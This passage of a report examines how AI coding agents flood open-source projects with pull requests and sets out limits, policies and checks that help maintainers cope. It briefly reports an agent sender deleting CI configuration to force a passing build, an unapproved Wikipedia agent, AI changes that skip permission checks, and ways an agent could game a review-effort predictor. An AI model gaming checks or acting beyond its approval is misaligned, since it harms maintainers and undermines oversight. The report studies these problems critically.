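Averages are a poor guide when a single contribution can matter more than all the others. In October 2026, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report. The flaw, which Anthropic's scanner had also found, was only the third that the project had rated as high severity since 2021. In the worst case, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file.

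The value formula can take this into account. If a share q of reports reveal a severe flaw, and each such discovery is worth V minutes, the average gain becomes p × S + q × V − H. If one in 500 reports reveals a severe flaw, a stream that otherwise loses 5.2 minutes per report breaks even when each discovery is worth 2,600 minutes, or about 43 hours. For software as widely used as curl, the damage avoided could be worth far more than that, though users would get most of the benefit while maintainers did all the work. These discoveries would barely affect the merge rate, since one report in 500 changes it by 0.2 percentage points.

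This is a good reason to read security reports from a tool whose average report is poor, but not to send more contributions of every kind, because a spelling correction has no chance of revealing a severe flaw. The argument also doesn't help once the volume has passed the trust threshold. If maintainers read only a quarter of the reports they get, the one that matters has a three in four chance of going unread unless something marks it out. The sender's own severity rating may not be enough, since curl's team downgraded even the one finding in November that the scanner had rated above low.

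An average can also hide rare harm. One developer in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* described an AI-written change that skipped most of a system's permission checks. If a reviewer approves such a change, the harm outweighs the benefit of many good fixes.

### What to measure

Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed 239 practitioners, argue that projects should make the demands on reviewers visible before contributions use up their time. Most of the figures needed to do this are easy to collect.

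| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Minutes spent on a sample of contributions, declined ones included | Handling cost |
| Whether maintainers would otherwise have made the merged changes, and how long that would have taken | Time saved |
| Merge rate, counting unanswered requests as unmerged | Value |
| Arrivals a week, and the largest number in one day | Capacity |
| Review hours that people actually had that week | Capacity |
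| Number waiting, and the age of the oldest | Capacity |
| Share that a person responded to, and share approved without comment | Trust |
| Good contributions found when rechecking a few closed ones at random | Trust |
| Reversals and bugs traced to merged contributions | Whether review has become too light |
| Severe security findings, listed one by one | Rare value that averages hide |

Someone has to time the work itself, because a pull request that stayed open for a week may have taken only four minutes to handle. Timing ten pull requests a month would be enough to replace the guesses in the formulas. Baltes and colleagues recommend tracking review effort, rework and later defects for the project as a whole. They warn against using the figures to judge individual developers, who would then work to improve their figures.

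The person running an agent can't measure how much time maintainers spend on its pull requests, but can count the comments people had to write, the rounds of review and the requests that nobody answered. They should track these figures separately for each project and also check the project's whole queue. In the example above, an agent that sends two pull requests a week adds little to the load, but if the project already receives 22 others a week, those two bring it to its limit.

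## Limiting how much an agent sends

A couple of extra pull requests a week can be more than a busy project can handle, so the first thing to limit is the number an agent sends. Dependency bots have had settings for this for years, and most of those settings would suit any agent that opens pull requests. The table lists the current options and defaults from GitHub's and Renovate's reference pages.

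| Limit | Dependabot | Renovate |
|---|---|---|
| Open requests | 5 for each package manager | 10, with at most 2 new ones an hour |
| Schedule | No default, so the project has to choose one | Can differ from package to package |
| Grouping | Optional, otherwise one request per dependency | Optional, and a group can wait until it has enough updates |
| Wait after a release | 3 days | None unless the project sets one |
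| Stopping | Pauses after 90 days without a response | Doesn't repeat a single update that somebody closed |

### Caps, schedules and groups

Dependabot stops opening pull requests for routine updates when five are open, and opens another only after someone merges or closes one. However many new releases there are, it can't open these pull requests faster than maintainers deal with them. The cap doesn't apply to security updates.

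A cap also saves machine time. Some projects require every request to include the latest code before it is merged, so each merge makes Renovate rebase the others (redo them on top of the new code), which runs their tests again. Merging ten requests one at a time then takes 55 test runs if all ten are open at once, but 30 if they are opened in two batches of five. Renovate's hourly limit spreads out the burst of requests after installation, when a project may have dozens of outdated packages, so the first ten arrive over about five hours.

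Requests that nobody can decide on can use up an agent's limit on open requests. If the limit is five and five updates are stuck on failing tests, a sixth never appears, even if it would have been easy to merge.

A schedule controls how often the bot looks for new versions. If a package releases a new version every working day, the bot can open about twenty pull requests a month when it checks daily, but only one when it checks monthly. Renovate can also slow updates for individual packages, and its manual gives the example of holding updates to Amazon's AWS SDK until Sunday night.

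With a slower schedule, routine bug fixes arrive later and each update contains more changes. GitHub recommends slowing the schedule only after checking that Dependabot's security updates are switched on, which requires two other settings. A project that skips this check may not receive urgent fixes at all.

Grouping puts several updates into one request, so twenty grouped updates cause one notification instead of twenty. A project can group packages by name, the size of the version change, or whether only developers need them. One group can now cover several package managers.

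But a large group of updates is harder to review, and if its tests fail, somebody has to find out which update was responsible while the harmless ones wait. Larger groups also fail more often. If each update has a 5% chance of breaking the tests, a group of five fails 23% of the time and a group of twenty fails 64% of the time. It makes sense to group small updates and keep major versions separate, since they often break compatibility.

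Grouping also makes it harder to decline updates from Renovate. If a maintainer closes a pull request for a single update, the bot won't propose that update again. But it does recreate closed pull requests for groups, because it has to reuse their names.

### Waiting after a release

Dependabot's three-day wait, called a cooldown, is mainly a defence against malicious releases. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which somebody stole an npm maintainer's login and published infected versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together the packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The infected versions were available for roughly two hours, long enough for a bot to propose them to many projects. GitHub chose three days because most such releases stay available for only a few hours. It acknowledges that a wait does little against a backdoor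 that stays dormant for longer.

Waiting also delays useful bug fixes by three days, and it saves less attention than one might expect. Renovate counts the wait separately for each release, so a package with a new version every day still produces an update every day, just later. Renovate advises putting such packages on a slower schedule instead.

Tanaka and colleagues studied the cooldown in the ten months when it was still optional. Among GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories, they found 1,462 active ones with a valid Dependabot configuration, and 135 of these (9%) had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. The adopters received a median of 54 Dependabot requests during the study, compared with 19 for the others, but only six adoptions had less noise as their sole stated aim. In 43 cases, people were responding to a warning from a security-checking tool, and in another 43 they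 gave no reason.

Most adopters kept the configuration simple. Of the general delays they set, 64% were seven days. Nobody later shortened a delay, and six delays went up from three or four days to seven. No project permanently dropped the cooldown, although three Homebrew repositories removed it temporarily while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests. The study didn't measure whether cooldowns prevented attacks or reduced the number of pull requests, so it gives no reason to prefer seven days to GitHub's three.

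### Stopping when nobody responds

Since January 2023, Dependabot has paused in projects where people ignore it, as GitHub's *Dependabot pull requests pause for inactivity* (2023) announced. According to GitHub's *Dependabot update pull requests no longer generated*, it now pauses when at least one of its pull requests has been open for more than 90 days and, in that time, nobody has merged or closed any of its pull requests, changed its settings or given it a command. It resumes as soon as somebody interacts with one of its pull requests. Even before pausing, it cuts down on notifications by no longer rebasing pull requests after 30 days.

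The pause spares abandoned projects many pointless messages, but it also stops security updates, which the other limits exempt. Dependabot announces the pause with banners on its open pull requests, in the project's settings and in the list of security alerts, but people who have ignored the bot for three months are unlikely to look there.

An uninvited agent should stop sending contributions much sooner than after 90 days without a response, because maintainers can't switch it off as they can Dependabot.

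### A small test of frequency and limits

Few researchers have changed a bot's limits and studied the effects. Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020) did so on a small scale in *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*. Their Refactoring-Bot tidies up Java code without changing its behavior. It worked for 41 days in a team of eleven software engineering students, who knew it was a bot.

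At first the bot opened one pull request a day, at 3 pm. After eleven days, the researchers interviewed the only two students who had interacted with it and changed its settings in response. It then ran only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the team met, and tried to open a request every half hour if fewer than four of its requests were open.

The team accepted ten of the bot's 14 requests, rejected none and left four open. Eleven of the 14 came from the first phase and three from the second, although the second was longer. The bot kept reaching its limit of four open requests and had to wait, and the students also dealt with fewer requests than before. Two of the four open requests had exposed a fault in the code that the team couldn't fix quickly. The students left these two open as reminders, so they counted towards the bot's limit and left it room for only two others.

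Some students liked the limit because a short list is easier to work through, but most decided afterwards that it hadn't been useful, including the two who had wanted it. They most often asked for someone to be responsible for reviewing the bot's work, because few of them had felt that it was their job. A limit can stop unread requests from piling up, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reviews them.

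The study covered one student team, and the researchers changed the schedule and the limit together, so it's unclear which mattered. The novelty may also have worn off. For a real project, the most useful lesson is probably to choose a reviewer before setting a limit.

### GitHub's controls for outside contributions

Maintainers depend on GitHub to limit other people's agents. Its older interaction limits were only temporary, but on 13 February it gave maintainers a more lasting setting that controls who can create pull requests (GitHub, 2026). They can restrict pull requests to collaborators, meaning people with write access to the repository, or turn them off entirely.

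By June, GitHub offered a milder control that lets a project limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close a request, or get one merged, before opening another. Requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's limit. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which exempts them from the limit without giving them write access.

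GitHub expects people who can open only a few pull requests to think harder about which changes to submit. It quotes Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the limit has made the team want to review pull requests again. This is encouraging, but GitHub chose the testimonials, and none includes figures.

Two details weaken the limit. Drafts, which the sender has marked as unfinished, don't count, so an agent can open any number of them. Closing a request also frees its place, so the faster maintainers decline requests, the more they can receive. In Raskin and colleagues' study of slop, the flagged requests typically closed within about six hours. At that rate, a sender with a limit of three who immediately replaced each closed request could send about twelve a day.

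GitHub has added several controls since then. On 29 June, it allowed projects to restrict issues to collaborators as well (GitHub, 2026). It then made an exception for trusted helpers who sort issues but can't change the code (GitHub, *Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). Since July, administrators have been able to archive pull requests, singly or in bulk, which closes and locks them and hides them from everyone but administrators (GitHub, *Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Archiving speeds up cleanup, but someone still has to decide what to archive. Organisations can also now set the pull request limit for all their repositories at once (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

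### What happened at Apache DataFusion

Between June and October 2026, DataFusion's backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests to 500, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled.

Lamb describes four changes the maintainers made. They limited people without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts. They asked agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and closed unsupervised requests more quickly. They used a script to label the most prolific authors, and became much more willing to close those authors' requests if review comments went unanswered. They also moved the tests into contributors' forks, which cut CI waits from more than seven hours on the worst days to minutes.

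On 1 December, however, the number of open requests was still climbing. The project can make senders supply the machine time, but it can't pass the reviewing on to them, because a sender can't decide whether a change suits DataFusion.

The limit of three applies to each account, so it does nothing about growth in the number of accounts. At three each, 167 accounts can keep 500 requests open. The backlog might well have been larger without the limit, but DataFusion's figures aren't enough to tell. Lamb also values the limit because it makes contributors choose which of their changes matter most and explain why, which helps the maintainers decide where to spend their review time.

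### What a limit per project can't stop

A per-account limit won't stop a flood of requests from many accounts that each send one, and most of the 1,074 authors in the slop study sent only one. A weekly limit on the project's total would stop the flood, but once the limit was reached, nobody else could send a request that week.

The opposite problem is one agent writing to hundreds of projects. GitHub admits that its limit does nothing about this, and in June it was still exploring ways to catch such senders. Lamb found several accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some that had sent over 500 requests.

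Suppose an agent keeps three requests open in each of 200 projects. It stays within every project's limit, but at ten minutes each, its 600 open requests will take 100 hours of maintainers' time. The maintainers of each project see only three modest requests. They would have to look up the account to realise that nobody could have read all 600 carefully, whereas the person who runs the agent knows the total from the start.

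### Projects that refuse outside pull requests

Some projects no longer accept pull requests from outsiders. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) names two, the drawing tool tldraw and the agent-building framework Flue. Flue automatically closes every outside pull request and converts it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or a discussion if it asks for a feature. The maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the code.

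Maintainers can learn what their own agents are good at. Lars Grammel, an engineer at the software company Vercel, argues that when an agent setup has often fixed a certain kind of bug, a team comes to trust it and can review its work faster than a stranger's. Vercel's AI SDK project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in late June 2026. Four weeks after Vercel started using its own agents on the backlog, it reported that they wrote 25 to 35% of the merged pull requests and closed 70 to 80% of issues. The figures don't measure whether the people who reported those issues were satisfied.

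If maintainers can generate a patch as easily as a stranger can, the useful part of a contribution is evidence of a problem, such as a bug report with steps to reproduce it. An agent can still send Flue that evidence. However, converting pull requests into issues doesn't reduce the number of submissions maintainers have to read, and it closes off the usual way for newcomers to become maintainers.

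### Debian's older answer

Long before coding agents existed, Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, had to deal with senders who wrote to many maintainers. A script that checks every package for the same fault can find hundreds of cases in an afternoon, and its owner may want to report them all.

Debian's developer handbook, the *Developer's Reference*, discourages people from reporting the same problem in more than ten packages. It suggests alternatives, such as adding a check to Lintian, a tool that maintainers already use to examine their packages. Anyone who still wants to file more than ten reports should first write to the main development mailing list, explain the problem and list the affected packages. Other developers can then say if the problem isn't real or somebody else is already reporting it.

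This rule counts reports on one topic across all recipients, so a sender can't get round it by sending only a few to each. A mistake also takes up some time for the readers of one message, rather than for hundreds of maintainers who each receive a report. But the rule relies on a mailing list that Debian's developers share. Projects on GitHub have no equivalent, so the person running an agent has to find a substitute, such as asking two or three of the affected projects first.

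### A sending rule for an agent

The following rule combines these limits into one budget for all projects. No study has tested its numbers, which are deliberately cautious starting points.

1. Set a budget for how many contributions the agent may send in 30 days, across all projects and accounts. Start with four. Pull requests, drafts and issues all count, even after someone closes them, and so do older ones that are still open. Also set a ceiling, which is the number that the person running the agent can read beforehand and answer questions about afterwards.
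2. Check each project before sending anything. Respect its limits, and send nothing if it refuses automated contributions. If its queue has been growing for weeks, choose another project.
3. Send a new project one contribution and wait for the outcome. After a merge, keep at most three open there, and group small related changes.
4. If the same fault affects more than ten projects, ask in a shared forum first, or try two projects and wait for their answers.
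5. After each merge, raise the budget by one, up to the ceiling.
6. After each refusal, halve the budget, rounding down, and send that project nothing more unless someone there asks. Treat 30 days of silence as a refusal, and don't send reminders.
7. If the budget reaches zero, stop until a person has read the refusals and decided whether to restart the agent.

Computers use a similar method to share an internet connection. Each one speeds up gradually while its data gets through and slows down sharply when some goes missing, so they can avoid overloading the connection without a central controller.

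The merge rate determines roughly where the budget settles. If *p* is the share of contributions that projects merge and B is the budget, the increases and cuts balance when p × 1 = (1 − p) × B ÷ 2, which gives:

B = 2p ÷ (1 − p)

An agent with an 80% merge rate can send about eight contributions every 30 days, and one with a 90% rate about 18, if the ceiling allows it. An agent with a 50% rate has a balance of only two, so two refusals in a row will stop it. Under this limit, the account that sent DataFusion twelve requests in three hours would have had to wait after the first.

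An agent should slow down when maintainers don't respond, even if their silence has nothing to do with the quality of its contributions, because another request does the most harm when a project is overloaded. This rule can hold back good agents, since even DataFusion's longtime contributors often wait weeks for a review.

A severe security flaw is the one exception. Once a person has confirmed it, they should report it privately straight away, even if the budget is used up.

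## Limiting what an agent may change and propose

An agent that sends only four pull requests a month can still waste all four on projects that don't accept AI-written code, or on problems nobody wants solved. So it also needs a limit on its scope, meaning which projects and files it may work on and what kinds of change it may make. Its scope depends first on what the project permits. An opt-out rule lets anyone contribute until the project objects, while an opt-in rule requires the project to agree first. A project can also approve a single stated task, after which the agent must ask again before doing anything else.

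### Wikipedia's approvals and GitHub's open default

The English Wikipedia approves bots task by task. Under its 2024 bot policy, the operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled editors, then usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and fixes any mistakes before the group decides. A completely new task usually needs a new request, and administrators may block an unapproved bot without warning.

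The policy also restricts some tasks that look harmless. Bots may not normally correct spelling without supervision, because nobody can foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. They shouldn't make purely cosmetic edits, which change a page's source text but nothing that readers see, because these clutter the lists that editors check. Wikipedia would have required approval and probably a supervisor for Orthographic Pedant, the typo-fixing bot of 2015, while GitHub required neither.

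Anyone can send a pull request to a public GitHub project unless its maintainers have restricted this, for example with the settings GitHub added in February 2026. Wikipedia's system would be hard to copy on GitHub because Wikipedia is one site with one approvals group, while each GitHub project has its own maintainers, few of whom have time to supervise trials.

LLVM, a large project that develops widely used compiler software, does something similar. It bans agents that act in its discussions or code without human approval, except for one bot that maintains the files used by the build tool Bazel. LLVM's project council approved that specific task.

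An approval process only works if operators apply. In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers recognized from the writing style that TomWikiAssist, an account that had been writing new articles, was an AI agent. It had never applied for approval, and editors blocked it for running unapproved bot scripts, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. It edited at a human pace, which the older rules were not designed to catch, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Anyone running an agent can still follow Wikipedia's procedure voluntarily by describing the task, getting agreement, running a small trial and checking every result.

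### Why Hacktoberfest became opt-in

Hacktoberfest is a yearly event run by the cloud company DigitalOcean to encourage open-source contributions. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt or a planted tree for four pull requests to any public projects on GitHub. InfoQ's *Hacked Off Hacktoberfest* (2020) reported that a social media promotion set off a wave of low-quality requests and that projects could not opt out. One request only added the heading "Great Work" to the introductory page of the HTML Standard, the specification for web pages. A post on domenic.me (2020) showed this example and asked DigitalOcean to get each project's consent.

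DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. From 3 October, pull requests counted only if the project had opted in by adding the topic "hacktoberfest" to its page or a maintainer had labelled the request as accepted. In opted-in projects, a maintainer also had to merge, approve or label each request. DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020) says maintainers had asked for the opt-in rule more than for almost anything else.

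DigitalOcean's *Hacktoberfest 2022* (2022) says that complaints about spam fell after the rules changed, and *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest* adds that maintainers noticed better contributions in 2021, although fewer people took part. The organisers had an interest in reporting success, and they had changed two rules at once. Requiring a maintainer's acceptance may have mattered as much as opt-in, because people could still send bad pull requests but no longer earned a shirt for them. An operator who measures an agent by the number of pull requests it opens brings back the incentive that DigitalOcean removed.

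### Bans, disclosure and human ownership

Many projects now have written rules on AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 245, then added 36 from well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it.

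Projects that allow AI rarely allow an agent to work alone. Only 26 of the policies explicitly reject autonomous agents, but 189 require a high level of human involvement, such as having a person understand and test the change, which an unsupervised agent can't provide. Only three policies accept a low level of human involvement.

Projects that ban AI contributions do so for different reasons. *You can contribute if you* examined the policies of 209 projects, 42 of which prohibit AI contributions. Thirty-four of these cited the burden on maintainers, 33 code quality and 24 copyright. Fourteen said that contributing is how people learn, and eight objected on ethical grounds, such as the energy AI uses or its makers' treatment of workers.

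Better models will weaken the quality argument for a ban, but not the arguments from copyright or learning. Some projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and someone who doesn't know where a model's output came from may not be able to certify this honestly. But a ban is hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell who wrote a change, so it mainly keeps out people who would have been honest about using AI.

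Disclosure, which 48.8% of the policies require, shows reviewers where to look more carefully. It too relies on honesty, and few contributors whose pull requests maintainers labelled "slop" had mentioned AI at the outset. The rules can also be vague. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found projects that ask for disclosure only if AI use is "significant" or "meaningful". The game engine Godot is more precise about what counts as substantial code, and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial.

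Projects' disclosure rules conflict, so an agent that uses the same format everywhere may break some of them. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message and forbids "Co-authored-by", which some agents add automatically, while Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By".

Under a rule of human ownership, the person who submits a change is responsible for all of it, even if a model wrote it. Hora and colleagues found this rule in 43.4% of the policies. LLVM adopted its version after AI-assisted nuisance contributions increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Its contributors must read everything a model wrote before asking for a review, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also has a "golden rule" that a change should be worth more to the project than the effort its maintainers spend reviewing it, which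 is the value threshold in words.

Maintainers don't have to detect AI to apply this rule, but they may have to question a contributor to find out whether they understand the code, which takes some of the time the rule is meant to save. LLVM gives maintainers a standard reply to paste that makes the contributor responsible for justifying the change.

Requiring contributors to take ownership of their changes seems the best default, because reviewers need somebody who understands the change, whatever tools that person used. A disclosure requirement takes little effort to add, and a ban makes most sense for projects that can't accept uncertain copyright or that exist partly to teach. There is little direct evidence on which of these policies works best. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that linked explicit AI policies with more disclosure and fuller review discussions, but this doesn't show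 that the policies saved maintainers work.

Hora and colleagues found no policy in most of the projects they searched. An operator shouldn't take that as permission to run an agent unsupervised, and can ask the maintainers first or choose a problem they have already agreed should be fixed. Policies also change quickly. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files that the researchers tracked, 84 dated from 2026 and about half had already changed, so an agent needs to read the current version each time.

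### What reviewers say they want

In an October 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries when AI-written pull requests deserve a review. Respondents could choose several answers, and 78.2% of them had reviewed at least ten such requests.

| Reviewers' answers about AI-written requests | Share |
|---|---|
| **Before starting a review** | |
| Tests must pass first | 66.5% |
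| The description must be clear | 56.9% |
| A known person must be going to maintain the code | 41.8% |
| Same criteria whoever wrote it | 19.2% |
| **Reasons to postpone or skip it** | |
| Vague or generic AI-generated description | 64.9% |
| Very large and not split into parts | 51.0% |
| Changes behaviour but has no tests | 51.0% |
| Failing tests that nobody has tried to fix | 39.7% |
| No response to earlier review comments | 33.9% |

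Passing tests were often not enough to get a change accepted. The survey described eight kinds of change, all with passing tests, and asked reviewers how likely they were to accept each without further explanation. For simple cleanup, 86.2% were likely to accept a person's change and 73.6% an AI's. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, the figures were 52.3% and 19.7%. Tests rarely cover enough to prove that the code still behaves the same, so reviewers have to rely more on the author's understanding. An agent's bug fix is easier to accept if a test can show that it works.

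Newcomers could earn trust during the review. Responding professionally to feedback mattered a lot to 82.4% of respondents, while an active GitHub profile mattered a lot to only 23.4%.

The survey asked reviewers for their views and did not observe their behavior. Respondents always answered about people's changes first, and the question about AI put more emphasis on human explanation, so the measured gaps between the two are probably too large. Reviewers may also be stricter in practice than they say. Only 12.6% said they would close a newcomer's request because it looked like unedited AI output, yet closing requests is the most common countermeasure in the policies that Hora and colleagues studied. An operator should prepare for requests to be closed more often than the survey suggests.

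### Predicting which requests will take the most effort

A project could also sort pull requests before anyone reads them. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33,707 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset, most of them by OpenAI's Codex.

Projects merged 28.3% of these requests within a minute, and the researchers conclude that agents do well at narrow tasks. But their figures for each agent imply that Codex accounted for about 98% of those merges. Projects merged 1.0% of Devin's requests and 0.1% of GitHub Copilot's that quickly. Codex's requests often go to the person who asked for the work, so the fast merges probably reflect who received the requests more than how good they were.

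Others were abandoned after feedback. The study counted a rejected request as abandoned if a person had commented on it and no new commit followed for more than 14 days. This applied to 3.8% of the 2,364 requests examined, ranging from 0.9% for Devin to 10.0% for Codex. About 90 cases are too few to support the study's broad claim that agents frequently fail once a reviewer asks for changes. However, the definition excludes requests that were still open, so it misses some abandoned ones.

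For the prediction, a request counted as high-effort if it had enough reviews and comments to fall in the top fifth of the requests used to train the model. The model used only what was known when the request opened, such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types, and whether the description contained a plan.

The researchers report the model's accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen high-effort request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. This model scored 0.96 when trained on older requests and tested on newer ones, but about 0.83 on projects it hadn't seen before. A model using size alone scored 0.93 and 0.65, so the other information helped most in unfamiliar projects.

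If a project flagged the 20% of requests with the highest scores, it would catch 69% of the high-effort ones. For example, if 200 of 1,000 requests were high-effort, the project would flag 200 requests and catch 138 of the high-effort ones. It would miss the other 62 and flag 62 ordinary requests. Flagging 200 at random would catch only about 40.

A high AUC doesn't rule out false alarms when high-effort requests are rare. Among requests that changed fewer than 51 lines, the AUC was also 0.96, but only 3.5% of those with the highest scores were high-effort.

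The model predicts how much discussion a request will cause, not whether the request is worthwhile. Replacing an outdated library in 80 files would take a lot of review whoever did it, but the project may badly need the change. A project should therefore use the score to decide what to ask for, such as a plan or a split into smaller parts, and not as a reason to close requests.

Dao and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest exempting requests linked to an issue. But two thirds of the requests in the slop study were linked to an issue, so the exemption should apply only if a maintainer has agreed to the change in that issue.

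The model also missed some small requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle subjective feedback. An agent could easily fool the model by adding words such as "plan:" or "steps:", which it uses to detect a plan, or by splitting one sprawling change into ten small requests. The data come from 2025, so a project would have to retrain the model on its own recent requests. A small project could instead ask for a plan whenever a request adds more than 500 lines, the threshold Dao and colleagues suggest for flagging requests.

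### Seven checks before opening a pull request

The person running an agent can prevent most of these problems before a maintainer sees anything. Each check below addresses a reason that projects or reviewers have given for rejecting requests.

1. The project's policy allows the contribution. The agent should look for an AI policy, the contribution guide and any file of instructions for agents. Breaking the AI policy was the reason that maintainers in the slop study gave most often. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells unsupervised agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets.
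2. The problem is real, and the maintainers want it solved. The agent should reproduce a bug in the current version and find an issue where a maintainer has agreed to a fix. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, requires agreement before any significant change because it has received thousand-line requests for features it never asked for. Some issues are off limits even though the project wants them fixed, such as those that LLVM reserves for beginners to learn from.
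3. Nobody is already working on it. This means searching the open requests and reading the comments on the issue. Maintainers rejected some of the slop requests as duplicates, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which duplication was a common reason for turning down people's requests too.
4. The change is small and has one purpose. It shouldn't include reformatting or unrelated improvements, since about half of the surveyed reviewers put off very large requests that aren't split up.
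5. The agent hasn't altered tests or CI settings to make the change pass. The project's original tests should run against the new code. Adding a test is fine, but a person should approve any edit to an existing one. In the slop study, one sender had deleted the CI configuration to get a successful build.
6. The evidence is attached. A bug fix needs a test that fails without it and passes with it, and a claim about speed needs measurements. Too little testing or proof was another reason for rejection in the slop study. LLVM gives a good example, a request that came with a machine-checked proof that the change was correct.
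7. A named person will answer for it. That person has read the change, can explain it and will help if it breaks something. Vitest, a testing tool, labels requests that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

If any check fails, the agent shouldn't open the request. Software can do much of the searching and testing, but a person has to judge whether the maintainers want the change, and only a person can take responsibility for it. This slows contributing, partly on purpose, because it restores some of the effort that used to show maintainers that a contributor was serious.

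### Turning a vague prompt into a bounded instruction

Lamb's example of a well-meant but damaging prompt was an instruction to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. It doesn't specify which projects, which bugs or how much code the agent may change, and it includes no instruction to stop.

Suppose the person about to type that prompt has a bookkeeping program that relies on an open-source library for reading spreadsheets, and the library drops the last row of some files. The maintainers have confirmed the bug in an issue and said they would welcome a fix. Their policy allows AI-written code that a person has reviewed. The instruction could then be:

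> Fix the missing-row bug described in the linked issue, in this library only. First confirm that the bug still happens in the current version and that nobody else is working on it. If you can't confirm both, stop and tell me. Change only the code that reads files, and add one test that fails without the fix. Don't edit existing tests, CI settings, dependencies or formatting. If the fix needs more than 100 lines, stop and describe the options. Run all the tests before and after the fix, then show me the change and both sets of results. Don't post anything or open a pull request.

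The person then reads the change, tries it on the files that caused the trouble, opens the request, discloses the use of AI if the policy requires it, and answers the reviewer's questions. If the agent notices other bugs, it can list them for the person, but each would have to go through the same checks.

The wording alone is a weak safeguard, because an agent can misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. It is safer to run the agent without the login it would need to post on GitHub. The 100-line limit is arbitrary, but it is meant to make the agent stop if the job turns out to be much bigger than the one the maintainers agreed to. Staying below the limit is little evidence that a contribution is good, since the median slop request added only 33 lines.

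An agent given this instruction will fix far fewer bugs than one given the original prompt, but the bug it does fix has already caused trouble for a user. The patches sent to SwiftTerm were worth the maintainer's time for the same reason.

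## Limiting an agent's effect on the people in a project

An agent can fix a confirmed bug in 30 lines and still annoy people who follow the project by mentioning six maintainers in its first comment or arguing when they reject the fix. Its social footprint is the effect it has on people through its messages, its mentions, what it says about its identity and how it responds to rejection. Whoever runs the agent can check most of this in its records.

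| Part of the footprint | What to check |
|---|---|
| People notified | Followers of the discussion, people mentioned by name, review requests |
| Length | How much people must read before they know what to do |
| Identity | Whether the first message identifies the agent and a person responsible for it |
| Answers to reviews | How many review comments led to a relevant change or a correct explanation |
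| Conduct after refusal | Everything the agent posted, anywhere, after a maintainer declined its work |

A comment notifies everyone following the discussion, and a mention can also notify someone who isn't following it. *Bots for Pull Requests* (Wessel, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) quotes a developer who got about 20 notifications a day from bot actions and saw no way to ignore them. It also cites a study of a bot that mentions possible reviewers, in which project owners wanted the bot to be simple and stable, contributors wanted it to be transparent, and reviewers wanted it to be selective. An uninvited agent can't know who wants to hear from it, so it should mention nobody and let the maintainers choose a reviewer.

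### Seven guidelines for bot messages

*Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, 2022) gives bot developers seven guidelines, based on a survey of 205 contributors and 23 maintainers, the 21 interviews behind the theory of bot noise, and design sessions with 32 people.

1. Be clear, concise and well organised. A coverage bot should report the overall result and link to the details.
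2. Choose a suitable place. If people only need to know whether a check passed, a status mark is better than a comment.
3. Give people something to act on. The news that coverage fell is little help without a suggested change.
4. Don't make the bot sound too human. Some developers find thanks from a program insincere, and a chatty bot can raise expectations that it then disappoints.
5. Explain what the bot is for, in a footnote or a link.
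6. Let people control notifications, for example by setting quiet hours or asking to hear about a pull request only after its tests pass.
7. Document the settings, with examples of what the bot will post under each.

The first and third guidelines can be hard to follow together, because a suggested change takes up more room than a percentage. The simplest solution is to put the next step near the top and link to the rest.

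The guidelines are based on what people said annoyed them. The researchers didn't test whether bots that follow the advice annoy people less, and they wrote before coding agents could hold a conversation. Watanabe and colleagues counted headings, lists and polite phrases such as "happy to" in coding agents' pull request descriptions. Requests with better-structured descriptions tended to get faster responses, but OpenAI's Codex was the only agent that used headings and lists often, and many of its requests went to the person who had asked for the work. Politeness didn't seem to win reviewers over. Cursor's descriptions used many polite phrases but drew the largest share of negative comments. Even so, projects merged more of its requests than those of any other agent except Codex.

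### Gathering bot messages in one place

Even short messages become a nuisance when many bots post them, so researchers proposed a mediator bot to collect other bots' messages. To design one, Wessel and colleagues showed 32 people a cartoon about an overwhelmed maintainer, set roughly ten years in the future, and asked them to finish the story. Most participants had experience with bots as maintainers or contributors.

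The participants suggested 22 ideas. The two most popular, with 11 supporters each, were to summarise the bots' comments and to move them out of the human conversation. Seven people wanted the mediator to post a single comment and keep updating it. Eight wanted it to welcome newcomers, which partly conflicts with the guideline against humanlike bots. One participant warned that a long greeting would irritate anyone who saw it in several projects.

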